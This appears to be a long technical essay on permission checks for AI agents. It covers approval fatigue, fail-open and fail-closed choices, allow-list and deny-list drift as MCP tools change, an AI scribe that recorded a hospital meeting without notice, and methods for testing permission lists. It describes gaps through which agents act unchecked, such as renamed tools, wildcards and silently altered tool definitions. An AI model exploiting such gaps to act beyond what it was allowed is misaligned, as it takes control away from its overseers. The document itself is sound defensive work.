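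When an agent asks a customer for approval, it may not have all the information the customer needs. Amazon's specification lets a business leave out its cancellation policy, so a customer could agree to a booking without learning whether cancelling costs anything. A missing policy doesn't mean there is no fee. The price listed for each open slot also excludes tax. The agent needs the policy before a cancellation too, because the business reports any fee in its reply, after the appointment has been cancelled. The slot may also become unavailable while the customer is deciding. `CreateAppointment` then returns an error, and the agent shouldn't treat the customer's approval as covering the next free time.

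When a coding agent asks for approval too often, users approve nearly every request. By default, Claude Code asked its user to approve every file change and command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, the alternative to these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97% (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

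Most commands are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in the same article, in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

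There are two reasons to discount this result a little. Anthropic was testing a replacement for the prompts, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a traveller spending her own money. But the fall from 17% to 5% within the same kind of session is hard to explain except by fatigue. Fatigue is also plausible because careful reading rarely changes the decision. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, someone who reads them all carefully approves 99 for every one they reject, and each reading delays work they want done.

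When an agent asks too often, some users turn the questions off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of trouble with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of questions in a session. In 31, the user couldn't tell from the question what the command would do. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. So users can turn an ask rule that triggers frequently into a permissive default, often without the operator's knowledge.

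The operator should first ask less often, because longer questions would probably make this worse if their number stayed the same. A booking agent that sought approval for each tool call in a flight change would ask about finding the customer, opening the reservation and searching for alternatives before asking about the change itself. Calls that only read data rarely need approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares the designs on the market, Claude Code cut its prompts by 84% by approving commands automatically inside a sealed-off environment. The same paper criticises prompts such as "Allow this action?" that give no further detail. An airline's agent should name the flight, the date, the passenger, the price difference and whether the change can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends stronger confirmation for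 actions that can't be undone.

People do reject requests when the question is worth answering. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it submitted for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. A plan is longer, but it concerns what the user wants, whereas a single command is often a technical step towards something they have already agreed to. Users may also reject a plan simply because they want a better one. Approving a whole trip at once has the further advantage of showing the traveller the total cost. If a traveller with a $1,000 limit separately approves a $600 flight and a $500 hotel, each approval is reasonable but the total is over the limit. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approval of single actions can't catch this sort of violation, because no single action contains it.

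Another way to reduce questions is to have a second model review the calls, as Claude Code now does by default. This reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 risky actions that Claude had actually attempted inside Anthropic, usually because it read more consent into the user's words than they meant. A model can similarly mistake "sort out my Friday flight" for permission to cancel it. Since a reviewing model can also time out or return nonsense, the operator again has to decide whether it fails open or closed.

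### What each choice costs

The cost comparison for unlisted calls also applies when a check fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the check is down, 2% of the agent's intended actions are wrong, and each wrong action costs $200 to fix. Failing open then costs an average of $0.02 \times 200 = \$4$ per action. Failing closed avoids that cost but also blocks the 98% of actions that are correct.

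If a blocked good action costs $3 because the customer tries again an hour later, failing closed costs $0.98 \times 3 = \$2.94$, less than failing open. If it costs $20 because some customers lose a fare or book elsewhere, failing closed costs $0.98 \times 20 = \$19.60$, almost five times as much as failing open.

When blocking is that expensive, it makes sense to hand the case to a person. Let $H$ be the cost of the person's time and $q$ the share of wrong actions that they catch. With $p$ as the share of actions that are wrong and $W$ as the cost of each, the average cost is

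$$H + p\,(1-q)\,W$$

Suppose a staff member spends $3 worth of time on each case and never refuses a good one. The table compares a staff member who catches 90% of the wrong actions with one who catches 13.6%, as the paid testers did.

| Choice while the check is down | Blocked good action costs $3 | Blocked good action costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Fail closed | $2.94 | $19.60 |
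| Ask a person who catches 90% | $3.40 | $3.40 |
| Ask a person who catches 13.6% | $6.46 | $6.46 |

Asking an attentive person is the cheapest option in the right-hand column. Asking an inattentive one is worse than having no check, because the operator pays for the person's time and most of the mistakes still get through. On these numbers, asking a person is better than failing open only if they catch more than 75% of the wrong actions. An outage tends to send every case to staff at once, so an operator who plans to rely on them has to keep the number of cases per person low enough for them to read each one.

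Calls made while the check is down are probably less likely to be wrong than unlisted calls. A default rule deals only with unlisted calls, which are unusual by definition. A failed check leaves every call undecided, and most of those are ordinary bookings that the list would have permitted. So an operator can reasonably refuse all unlisted calls but send calls to staff when the check is down. As with unlisted calls, the case for refusing is stronger if an attacker can cause the failure.

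The response can differ by tool. During an outage, a flight status lookup can still run because it carries little risk, but a cancellation should wait. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which describes a check for robots that fails closed, acknowledges that stopping everything may itself cause failures when time is short. *AuthGuard-R* addresses this by authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping the robot or asking a person for help, under a separate policy with narrow conditions. All other actions stay blocked, and a crash of the check never allows the robot to carry out the model's raw command.

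A booking agent's emergency set could be the flight-status lookup and `transfer_to_human_agents`. The operator would store this list with the program that runs the calls, so it still works when the main list or the policy service doesn't. Without it, an agent that blocks every call when its check fails can't pass the customer to staff.

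## How lists go out of date when services change

An emergency list works only as long as the airline has tools called `get_flight_status` and `transfer_to_human_agents`. If the airline renames the handover tool, the stored list contains the name of a tool that no longer exists, and the operator may not find out until the next outage. This is list drift, the growing mismatch between a list and the service it describes as either changes.

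### Four changes to the airline's tools

The rebooking agent for the τ²-bench airline needs nine of the fourteen tools. Its operator could write an allow-list of those nine or a deny-list of the other five:

```
allow-list:  the six read tools, calculate,
             update_reservation_flights,
             transfer_to_human_agents

deny-list:   book_reservation, cancel_reservation,
             update_reservation_passengers,
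             update_reservation_baggages, send_certificate
```

As before, $T$ is the airline's set of tools when the operator writes the lists, $A$ is the allow-list and $D = T \setminus A$ is the deny-list, so at first they permit the same calls. Let $T'$ be the airline's tools a year later. The allow-list now permits $A \cap T'$, while the deny-list permits

$$T' \setminus D = (A \cap T') \cup (T' \setminus T)$$

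The extra term $T' \setminus T$ contains every tool name that didn't exist when the operator wrote the list. If the airline adds a tool called `refund_to_card`, the allow-list blocks it, while the deny-list lets the agent issue refunds before anyone at the operator knows the tool exists.

When a service renames a tool, a list that uses the old name no longer matches it. If `update_reservation_flights` becomes `change_flights`, the allow-list blocks every flight change. Somebody will probably notice within a day, because the rebooking agent will send all its customers to staff. If `cancel_reservation` becomes `cancel_booking`, the deny rule no longer applies, and the agent can cancel trips. The old rule is still in the file, so an administrator who reads the list will think cancellations are blocked.

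When the airline withdraws a tool, the tool's entry stays on the list. This does no harm at first, because a call to a missing tool returns an error. But the airline may later reuse the name. Suppose it withdraws `calculate`, since models can do the sums themselves, and a year later gives the name to a tool that prices a flight change and charges the difference to the customer's card. The old allow-list entry would let the agent call the new tool.

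Neither an allow-list nor a deny-list reflects a change in what a tool does if the tool's name stays the same. If `search_direct_flight` starts to hold the cheapest seat for 24 hours, both lists will still permit the call, and an agent that runs twenty searches for an undecided customer could take twenty seats off sale.

| Change at the airline | Allow-list | Deny-list |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `refund_to_card` | Refuses it | Permits it unseen |
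| Renames `update_reservation_flights` | Refuses all flight changes | Still permits them |
| Renames `cancel_reservation` | Still refuses cancellations | Permits them unseen |
| Withdraws `calculate` and `send_certificate` | Keeps a stale entry for `calculate` | Keeps a stale entry for `send_certificate` |
| Makes `search_direct_flight` hold seats | Permits it unseen | Permits it unseen |

State rules can go out of date even if the tools stay the same. The combined list forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets. If the airline renames that fare "economy light", the rule no longer matches any tickets, so it blocks no changes. A permit rule that listed the changeable fares would refuse changes on economy light tickets because the new name isn't on its list. A clinical alert can go out of date in much the same way when drug codes change.

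The operator can also make the list out of date by editing it. If an administrator forbids flight changes during a fault and forgets to delete the rule, the list will still block those changes after the service is working again.

### Wildcards and Amazon's default policy

An allow-list keeps out new operations only if its entries are exact names. An entry such as `search_*` covers the airline's two search tools today, but it would also cover a future `search_and_book`. Some patterns are broader still. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Code rule `Bash(*)` matches every command the agent can type. brewpirate's *Rule grammar*, a third-party guide to rules in this format, explains that `mcp__puppeteer__*` covers every tool on the server named `puppeteer`. A similar entry for the airline would allow `refund_to_card` as soon as the airline released it, even though the default still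 refuses unlisted calls.

A vendor's guide, *How to Configure Claude Code Permissions*, recommends a pattern of this kind with one exception:

```
allow:  mcp__workspace__*
deny:   mcp__workspace__delete_workspace
```

This deny-list has a single entry. If the vendor renamed the tool to `remove_workspace`, the allow pattern would match the new name but the deny rule wouldn't, so the agent could delete a workspace without asking anyone.

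Patterns are safer in deny rules, where a broad one also covers future operations. A rule against `cancel_*` still works after `cancel_reservation` becomes `cancel_booking`, although it wouldn't catch `void_reservation`. AWS gives similar advice about `NotAction`, a rule element that matches every action except those it names. It blocks actions Amazon adds later when used in a deny rule, but can unintentionally permit them in an allow rule.

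Amazon Web Services (AWS) also uses a wildcard in its default policy for customers' accounts, `FullAWSAccess`, which allows every service. AWS attaches the policy to the top of a customer's organisation, and to each organisational unit (a group of accounts) when the customer creates it. New services are therefore open until the customer replaces the policy with an allow-list.

An allow-list attached alongside `FullAWSAccess` has no effect, because AWS combines all the policies at the same level. If one policy permits two services and another permits everything, the accounts below may use everything.

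Where a company attaches the list also matters, because an action needs permission at every level. If the company replaces the default at the top, the list also limits any unit it creates later. If it replaces the default only on existing units, a new unit starts with `FullAWSAccess` and nothing above restricts it. The list then goes out of date because the company has grown, even if no service has changed.

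### Tools that change while an agent is using them

Amazon launches services now and then, but an agent's tools can change in the middle of a conversation. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month in July. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, and the program around the agent, called the client, requests a list of tools from the server.

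Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the set of tools a server offers "MAY change over time". Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions*, a guide for Python developers, begins "A server's catalog is not fixed". Its example is a notebook server whose `enable_search` tool adds a `search` tool when called.

The client learns of a change through a notice, but only if all of the following happen:

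1. The server declares that it sends such notices.
2. The client opens a subscription and asks for changes to the tool list. According to the specification's own page on the subject, Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server must not send notices that the client hasn't requested.
3. The server sends the notice, which the specification recommends but doesn't require.
4. The connection is open at that moment. Servers don't store missed notices, so a client that reconnects has to subscribe again and fetch the whole list.

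The notice doesn't describe the change. To find out what changed, the client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one, but the specification doesn't require the comparison. *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks, points out that a server can change a tool's definition after the user has approved it, and the client has no built-in way to detect this. A dishonest server would make such a change without sending the notice.

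Clients also handle notices differently. According to Anthropic, Claude Code fetches the new tools automatically, without reconnecting. In *MCP*, a thread on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, users complained that their client ignored the notices, so new tools never appeared. Automatic fetching is more convenient, and it is safe with an allow-list of exact names, because the agent sees the new tool but can't call it without a person's approval. If the allow-list uses a pattern that covers the whole server, the agent has permission to call the new tool as soon as it is fetched.

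The July version of the protocol makes comparison a little easier. Each list now comes with a hint about how long the client may rely on its copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also notes that lists no longer vary between connections. They can still vary with the caller's login. An administrator may see a different set of the airline's tools from the agent, so the comparison should use the agent's login.

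### How often tools change

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and removed 22.1%. In the published packages, the most common changes were reworded descriptions and new tools. On servers run by a hosting company, changes to a tool's parameters were more common, perhaps because renaming or removing a live tool immediately breaks its users' software.

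Their benchmark includes a rail-ticket tool called `get-tickets`. The altered version keeps this name but has a new minimum-price filter and different instructions for entering the departure station. A language model made these changes to imitate real ones. An allow-list would rightly permit the altered tool, but it would also permit it if the change were harmful. Task scores also fell after such changes, by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so an agent can do worse even when its list is still correct.

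In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry, a public catalogue where developers publish them. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address, and 40.6% had changed "silently", keeping the same names while the description or destination changed. Many of these changes may have been harmless, since 36.4% of the servers had changed their description, possibly only to improve the wording.

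More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can tell a routine move from a takeover. If a booking agent's allow-list identified such a server only by name, the agent would now send passengers' names and dates of birth to a machine that nobody had reviewed. According to the protocol, a server's name might not be unique, so an allow-list entry should include the server's address as well as its name.

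Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, compared 120 snapshots of the same registry over 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If a different set of servers changed each day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0147)^{30} \approx 36\%$$

The measured share was 11.9%. The same servers change repeatedly. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, while about three-quarters never changed. These results are closer to Kraishan's than they first appear, because Kraishan's 51.1% excludes servers with only one version. With those included, the share is 21%.

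Neither registry study shows how often tools change, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. The servers also aren't much like an airline. Most are small community projects, and the median one has a single star on GitHub, where developers star projects they like. An airline with paying partners presumably makes fewer changes and announces them. But changes to tools may matter more than they used to, because an operation that a deny-list misses is increasingly likely to modify something. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, in which tools that modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

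### An invitation list at an Ontario hospital

In September 2024, an AI note-taking program recorded a clinical meeting at an Ontario hospital. The program got into the meeting through the calendar of a physician who had left 15 months earlier, according to a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025).

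The physician left in June 2023. He had joined the meeting group with his personal email address, against hospital policy. The law professor Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the hospital deactivated his work account, but this didn't remove his personal address from the invitations. The meeting's organiser didn't remove him either, so the invitations kept arriving.

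In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai, which transcribes meetings, on his own device and gave it access to his calendar. On 23 September the program found the link to the hospital's virtual hepatology rounds, in which physicians discuss patients with liver disease. It joined and recorded the meeting without notice. The physicians discussed seven patients, and the transcript included names, diagnoses and treatment. The hospital found out when the program emailed the people on the invitation a summary and a link to the transcript.

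That email had 65 recipients. When the hospital asked them to delete it, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital.

An invitation list is an allow-list, because only the people on it get the link. This one had no expiry dates, so the physician's entry remained after the reason for it had gone. Overly broad permissions often go unnoticed, and nobody noticed this one for 15 months. The entry originally admitted only the physician, but once he connected Otter.ai to his calendar, it also admitted a program that records meetings and distributes what it records.

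The hospital responded by setting its firewall to block staff from using named AI tools, including Otter.ai, while on site. This deny-list probably would not have prevented the breach, because the program was on a former employee's own device. It also won't stop a note-taker that isn't on the list. The hospital told staff to use only approved tools as well, but this allow-list binds only people who still work there.

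Two recommendations from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario address the cause more directly. One is that the hospital audit its process for when somebody leaves, to ensure that it immediately revokes all access, including calendar invitations. The other is a compulsory online lobby for meetings about patients, where the host must admit each participant manually. The lobby is an ask rule, and it would have stopped the program if the host had noticed that the name didn't belong. But a busy host might admit everyone when dozens of people are invited.

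A scheduling agent could make this kind of drift worse. If it has permission to move a recurring meeting, it will send the new time and link to everyone on the invitation, including people who left years ago. This can happen even when the agent's permission list is up to date, because the stale entry is in the meeting's list.

### Methods of upkeep

Operators can keep a list current in several ways, and each catches a different kind of drift:

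| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Announced changes, including changes to the written policy | Changes that nobody announces |
| Expiry dates | Permissions that nobody needs any more | New operations and changed meanings |
| Fixed versions | Any change to software that the operator runs | Changes at the outside service |
| Comparison with the reviewed set | Added, renamed and removed tools, and altered definitions | New behaviour behind an unchanged definition |
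| Usage records | Permissions that the agent doesn't use | Harmful use of permissions that it does |

**A named owner** is the person who receives the airline's announcements and has the authority to edit the list. If the airline shortens its free-cancellation period from 24 hours to 12 but its tools stay the same, no program will notice, but somebody who reads the new policy can change the state rule. The warnings from the other four methods are also useless unless somebody has the job of reading them. At the Ontario hospital, the meeting organiser in effect owned the invitation but had nothing to prompt a review.

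With yearly expiry dates, an allow-list entry would have come up for renewal at least once in the 15 months after the physician left. An expired entry blocks the agent even if the tool is still needed, so the owner should get a reminder a few weeks before. Expiry dates are dangerous on deny rules because the agent may be able to do what a rule prohibited once it lapses. A deny rule should instead have a review date and stay in force until somebody deletes it.

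An operator that runs an MCP server on its own machines can install one exact version and upgrade only after a review. New tools then can't appear mid-conversation. But this keeps only the server program the same, and most booking tools pass requests on to an airline or hotel whose systems keep changing.

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks, with every version fixed. Seven tools began to respond differently, three of them after the researchers had reinstalled the same version. Fixing versions is supposed to prevent change, so about one tool in eight is a lot, although a different response isn't necessarily harmful.

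**Comparison with the reviewed set.** The operator saves the set $R$ of reviewed tools and regularly compares it with the set $T'$ that the service offers now. Names in $T' \setminus R$ are new or renamed, and names in $R \setminus T'$ have disappeared. This comparison helps deny-lists most, because it shows which new tools they would let through. If the check refuses those tools until the owner has reviewed them, the deny-list becomes an allow-list of reviewed tools.

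Comparing names doesn't catch a tool that has changed but kept its name. To detect such changes, the operator can save a hash of each tool's definition and compare it with later ones. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if any character does. This comparison would have caught the rail-ticket tool's extra filter. The owner could leave a read tool with a new description running until the review, but should probably suspend a write tool. Kraishan recommends that clients also record the server's address and the hash of its software on first use, and alert the user if either changes.

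Bharti recommends re-checking an entry whenever its hash changes and also sweeping the whole catalogue periodically. In Bharti's data, a company that re-checked only servers that had changed before, and had time to re-check 5% of all servers, would have caught only about 27% of the known servers that changed and none of those that had just joined the registry. Over the last 30 days of the study, about 2 descriptions changed per 1,000 entries per day, so a company that used 50 typical services would have had only about one changed description to read every ten days.

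If a tool's behaviour changes but its definition stays the same, the operator has to compare responses. Chen and colleagues propose saving a set of test requests and the tool's answers while the operator still trusts the tool. Later the program resends a random selection of those requests, ignores parts of the answers that always vary, such as timestamps, and rejects the tool if the answers differ too much. In their tests, 32 requests were enough to reject eight of the ten altered tools more than 99% of the time. The other two passed however many requests the program sent, because none of the saved requests used the part that had changed.

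They also tried the method on an agent that worked through 16 tasks with altered tools. Corrupted data reached the agent in 15 tasks without the comparison and in 9 with it. The agent completed the tasks about equally often either way, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks would have missed the problem.

Comparing responses suits read tools whose responses are stable, such as a list of airports, which should look the same next week. It doesn't suit a flight's status, which is expected to change. Write tools are harder to check, because testing `cancel_reservation` means cancelling a reservation. An operator would need a test copy of the airline's system, and the copy might not change at the same time as the real one. The method also misses effects that don't appear in the response. If `search_direct_flight` started holding seats but returned the same flights as before, it would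 pass.

Operators should compare versions of their own list as well. AWS offers an automatic check that can prove whether a new version of a policy permits more than the old one. This detects the change when an administrator replaces three exact names with a wildcard. It doesn't detect a new operation that an existing wildcard covers, because the policy hasn't changed.

If usage records show that the rebooking agent hasn't called `calculate` in six months, the owner can remove it from the allow-list so that a future tool of the same name can't inherit the permission. The owner should keep rarely used tools that matter when they are needed, such as the handover to staff. A single failed call isn't a good reason to delete an entry either. Liu, Hu and colleagues tested remote MCP servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%, but many of the failures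 were server errors of the kind that can be temporary.

The owner of a deny-list can look for outdated rules by tracking how often each one blocks a call. If the rule against `cancel_reservation` normally blocks several calls a week and then blocks none for a month, the agent may have stopped trying to cancel trips, or the airline may have renamed the tool. The owner can check by searching the log for cancellations under another name.

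## Testing a permission list

The owner who corrects an outdated rule still has to find out whether the new version works. A permission list can be wrong in two ways, through wrongful writes and through over-blocking, and each error has its own rate:

$$\text{wrongful-write rate} = \frac{\text{forbidden writes that the list permits}}{\text{forbidden writes in the test}}$$

$$\text{over-blocking rate} = \frac{\text{permitted actions that the list refuses}}{\text{permitted actions in the test}}$$

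A tester has to measure both wrongful writes and over-blocking, because a check can easily avoid the first by refusing everything or the second by permitting everything.

The five sample requests for the τ²-bench airline contained two forbidden writes and three permitted actions. The lists scored as follows:

| List | Wrongful writes | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of the eight tools that write nothing | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
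| Deny-list of two tools | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Combined list | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The combined list scored perfectly only because none of the five requests exposed its two faults. It allows forbidden cancellations and blocks cabin upgrades.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* measured how often the check on its 16 airline rules allowed a write that broke a rule and how often it refused a correct one. The researchers replayed the 100 conversations recorded with the check switched on and found no write that broke a rule. They also sent the check the 49 writes in the benchmark's reference solutions, and it refused none of them. But the replay used the same 16 rules as the check, so it could show that the check enforced its rules but not that the rules match the policy. And the researchers had already corrected two of the rules after an audit against the reference solutions,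 so it isn't surprising that the corrected rules let those solutions pass.

### Choosing the cases

For each rule, a test set needs calls that the check must permit, calls that it must refuse, and calls on the boundary between the two. Boundary cases matter because a rule with a slightly wrong number gives the right answer in almost every other case. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a checker that uses a model-written checklist for each tool, listed three free bags for some gold members when the airline policy gives them four. A customer with two bags, or with six, would get the same answer under either limit, so only a customer who claims a fourth free bag exposes the mistake.

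The tester has to take the expected answers from the written policy, because answers copied from the list would repeat its errors. *PolicyGuard* compared all 48 checklist items with the policy by hand and found the wrong bag limit, along with two requirements that the policy doesn't contain, one of which made the agent explain refund timing before acting. Most of the mistakes made the checker too strict, so a test set of only forbidden actions would have missed them.

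Here is part of a test set for the airline, with the check's clock fixed so that the answers don't change from day to day:

| Tool call | Reservation | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| `cancel_reservation` | Business class, nobody has flown | permit |
| `cancel_reservation` | Business class, first leg flown | refuse |
| `cancel_reservation` | Uninsured economy, booked 23 h 59 min ago | permit |
| `cancel_reservation` | Uninsured economy, booked 24 h 1 min ago | refuse |
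| `update_reservation_flights`, new cabin, same flights | Basic economy | permit |
| `update_reservation_flights`, same cabin, new flight | Basic economy | refuse |
| `update_reservation_flights`, same cabin, new flight | Economy | permit |
| `update_reservation_flights`, same cabin, new flight | Fare class missing | refuse |
| `refund_to_card` | Any | refuse |

Some rules are small enough to test completely. The cancellation rule depends on six yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone has flown and whether the insurance covers the reason. That makes $2^6 = 64$ combinations, of which the policy permits 29. If each fact can also be missing, there are $3^6 = 729$. A program can test all of them in moments, but a person has to decide the correct result for the unusual ones. For example, a missing fare class shouldn't matter if the customer booked two hours ago.

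Boundary cases also expose gaps in the policy itself. The airline forbids changes to a trip's origin or destination, but the policy doesn't make clear whether this covers a switch from New York's LaGuardia airport to JFK. The benchmark's reference solutions make that switch, so *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* rewrote its rule to permit it. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reviewed conversations from an earlier version of the same benchmark and counted the switch as a violation. The list doesn't settle the question, so someone at the airline has to decide, and the decision then becomes a line in the table.

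### Running the table at every change

Some faults in a permission list can be found before anyone runs a test case. Yu and colleagues had a language model turn written policies into rules, then used a program to check whether each rule could work. Of the 79 candidate rules for an airline, 36.7% named real tools but could not function as written, as did 13.2% of the 53 for an online shop. The shop's policy said to authenticate customers first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no customer could ever be authenticated.

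For each rule, the program checks that the tool exists, that it accepts the detail the rule uses, and that the rule doesn't block the only tool that could satisfy it. These checks take milliseconds, but they examine one rule at a time, so two rules that each block the tool the other needs can still pass.

Next, a program sends every call in the table to the permission check and compares the answers with the expected decisions. This test should run whenever somebody edits the list, updates the check or learns that the airline has changed its tools. It doesn't use the language model, so there are no model calls to pay for.

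Gupta's AgentTrustCI runs tests like these whenever developers build their software, so a wrong answer can block a release. Its checks cover which tools the agent called and with what details, whether the answer matches the tools' results, and the order of the calls. Gupta tried it on 55 invented cases, 30 with a deliberate fault and 25 without. The full set of checks classified all 55 correctly, while a test that only confirmed the agent had produced an answer caught none of the 30 faults.

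The perfect score shows mainly that the program does what its author intended, since Gupta wrote both the cases and the checks and made each fault visible to only one set of checks. The speed is more informative, because at an average of about 3.4 microseconds per case, even a table with thousands of rows would add almost no time to a release.

A test of a forbidden action passes when the check refuses the call, so a log full of refusals can mean the list is working. The test program must not automatically update its expected answers to match the newest version's results. If the airline renamed its flight-change tool and the check began refusing every change, an automatic update would record those refusals as correct. Gupta says that a person should review each new expected answer.

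### Deleting a rule to see whether a test fails

A table can pass every time because it tests too little. To check for this, the tester copies the list, deletes one rule from the copy and runs the table again. If every test still passes, the table doesn't cover that rule. The tester then restores the rule and repeats the process for each of the others. Software engineers call this mutation testing.

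The combined airline list had 12 entries: permission for eleven tools and one forbid rule. Run against the five sample requests, the deletions come out like this:

| Deleted entry | Does a test fail? |
|---|---|
| Permission for `get_flight_status`, `book_reservation` or `cancel_reservation` | Yes, the matching request no longer goes through |
| Forbid rule for basic economy changes | Yes, the forbidden change goes through |
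| Permission for `update_reservation_flights` | No |
| Permission for any of the other seven tools | No |

The five requests detect only 4 of the 12 deletions. They miss the deletion of the flight-change permission because the only request that uses that tool is a forbidden change, which the check refuses with or without the permission. The airline could block every flight change and all five tests would still pass.

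Alterations other than deletion are also useful. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) lists some for access rules, such as turning a permission into a prohibition or the reverse, and adding a new rule to test the default. For bookings, the tester could also widen an exact name to `update_*` or change 24 hours to 25.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, measured how much ordinary tests miss. They made 1,084 deliberate changes, one at a time, to ten sample systems in which several AI agents share work, and ran the agents 29,601 times. One of the systems, which serves airline customers, has an agent that books seats and another that answers common questions and must not use the seat-booking tool. If a developer deletes that restriction, most customers still get a correct reply.

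Ordinary test suites caught only 19% to 28% of the deleted restrictions, the lowest share for any kind of change. These suites were a developer's quick checks, random tests, and tests of whether the agent completed its task. A suite that tested every restriction directly caught them all, though its design nearly guaranteed this. The ordinary suites' figures were low partly because deleting a restriction in these systems did not by itself give the agent the tool, so a test had to detect a missing refusal rather than a completed booking. Still, when the criterion was whether a forbidden call occurred, the best ordinary suite caught only 55.9% of changes.

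A deletion that no test detects can also mean that the rule is redundant. If the default already refuses `send_certificate`, then deleting a deny rule for it changes nothing today. The rule may still be worth keeping in case another team later permits the tool. To test the deny rule, the tester adds a rule that permits everything and confirms that `send_certificate` is still refused.

The same method can test the software that checks the list. *Text2NGAC* (2026), which turns written policies into access rules, altered its own rules in eight ways to test its verifier. The alterations exposed a gap that had gone unnoticed when the verifier shipped. The experiment took about 18 seconds per dataset.

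### Breaking the check on purpose

The table shows what the check does when it works. The tester also has to cause the failures that would leave it without an answer, preferably on a test copy of the airline's system:

| Fault | What the tester does | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Replaces the file with an empty one | The check refuses to start and reports an error |
| Misspelt rule | Writes `cancel_reservaton` in a deny rule | The check reports an unknown tool |
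| No policy service | Starts the check with the network disconnected | Writes stop and the handover to staff still works |
| Slow policy service | Delays each verdict past the time limit | Writes stop, and a late "permit" doesn't release them |
| Missing record | Makes the database return no fare class | The check refuses the flight change |
| Crash | Stops the check while a call is waiting | The test airline has no new booking |

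An empty file is worth testing separately because its meaning varies between products. It also helps to test with the network disconnected before the permission check starts, as well as during it, because the first of these tests would have exposed the fault that AWS disclosed in July 2026.

After each fault, the tester should look at both the check's reply and the reservation database, because a denial that comes too late doesn't undo a booking. Calls that got no verdict need their own label in the results. Gupta gives the same advice for language models that judge recordings. When the judge times out or returns nonsense, the case should go to a person as "unassessed" and not count as a pass.

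### Record-only mode and the weeks after release

Real traffic includes requests that testers don't think of when they invent cases. Before a new list takes effect, the operator can run it on real traffic in record-only mode, which NIST calls audit mode, while the old list stays in force. The operator then has to read only the calls on which the two lists disagree.

The easiest way to test a permission list is to replay it over past conversations. Yu and colleagues did this with recordings of an unguarded agent, counting how often each rule would have refused a call in a conversation that ended successfully. The model had turned a phone company's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request into a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The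 same condition also guarded the tool that restores a customer's phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend repairing a rule for one tool at a time, since deleting this one would have removed a sound protection from the phone line tool.

They flag a rule for repair if it refuses at least 90% of such calls. This threshold catches rules that are nearly backwards but misses rules that are moderately too strict. For example, one airline rule refused five of the six calls to a tool (83.3%) and was not flagged.

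Replay has two further limits. A successful conversation can still contain a forbidden call, so refusing a call in one isn't always over-blocking. The recording also continues as if the call had not been refused, whereas a live agent would have tried something else. Record-only mode on live traffic has the second limit too. Neither method reveals anything about tools that the old setup hid from the agent.

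When the new list takes effect, it is safer to start small. AWS's *Service control policy examples* advises administrators to test a policy on a separate group of accounts that resembles the real one, then extend it slowly to broader groups. A travel company could start with one of its four agents.

After release, the operator should track refusals per 1,000 calls, separately for each rule and tool, since raw counts rise with call volume. If one rule's refusals jump from 5 to 40 per 1,000, either the list has started blocking legitimate requests or the agent has started attempting more forbidden ones, perhaps because the company switched to a new model. The rate is the same in both cases, so someone has to read a sample of the refused calls to find the cause. To find wrongful writes, the operator also has to sample the writes that ran.

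### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a list gives the wrong answer on a share $p$ of some kind of call. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one for which this chance is 5%:

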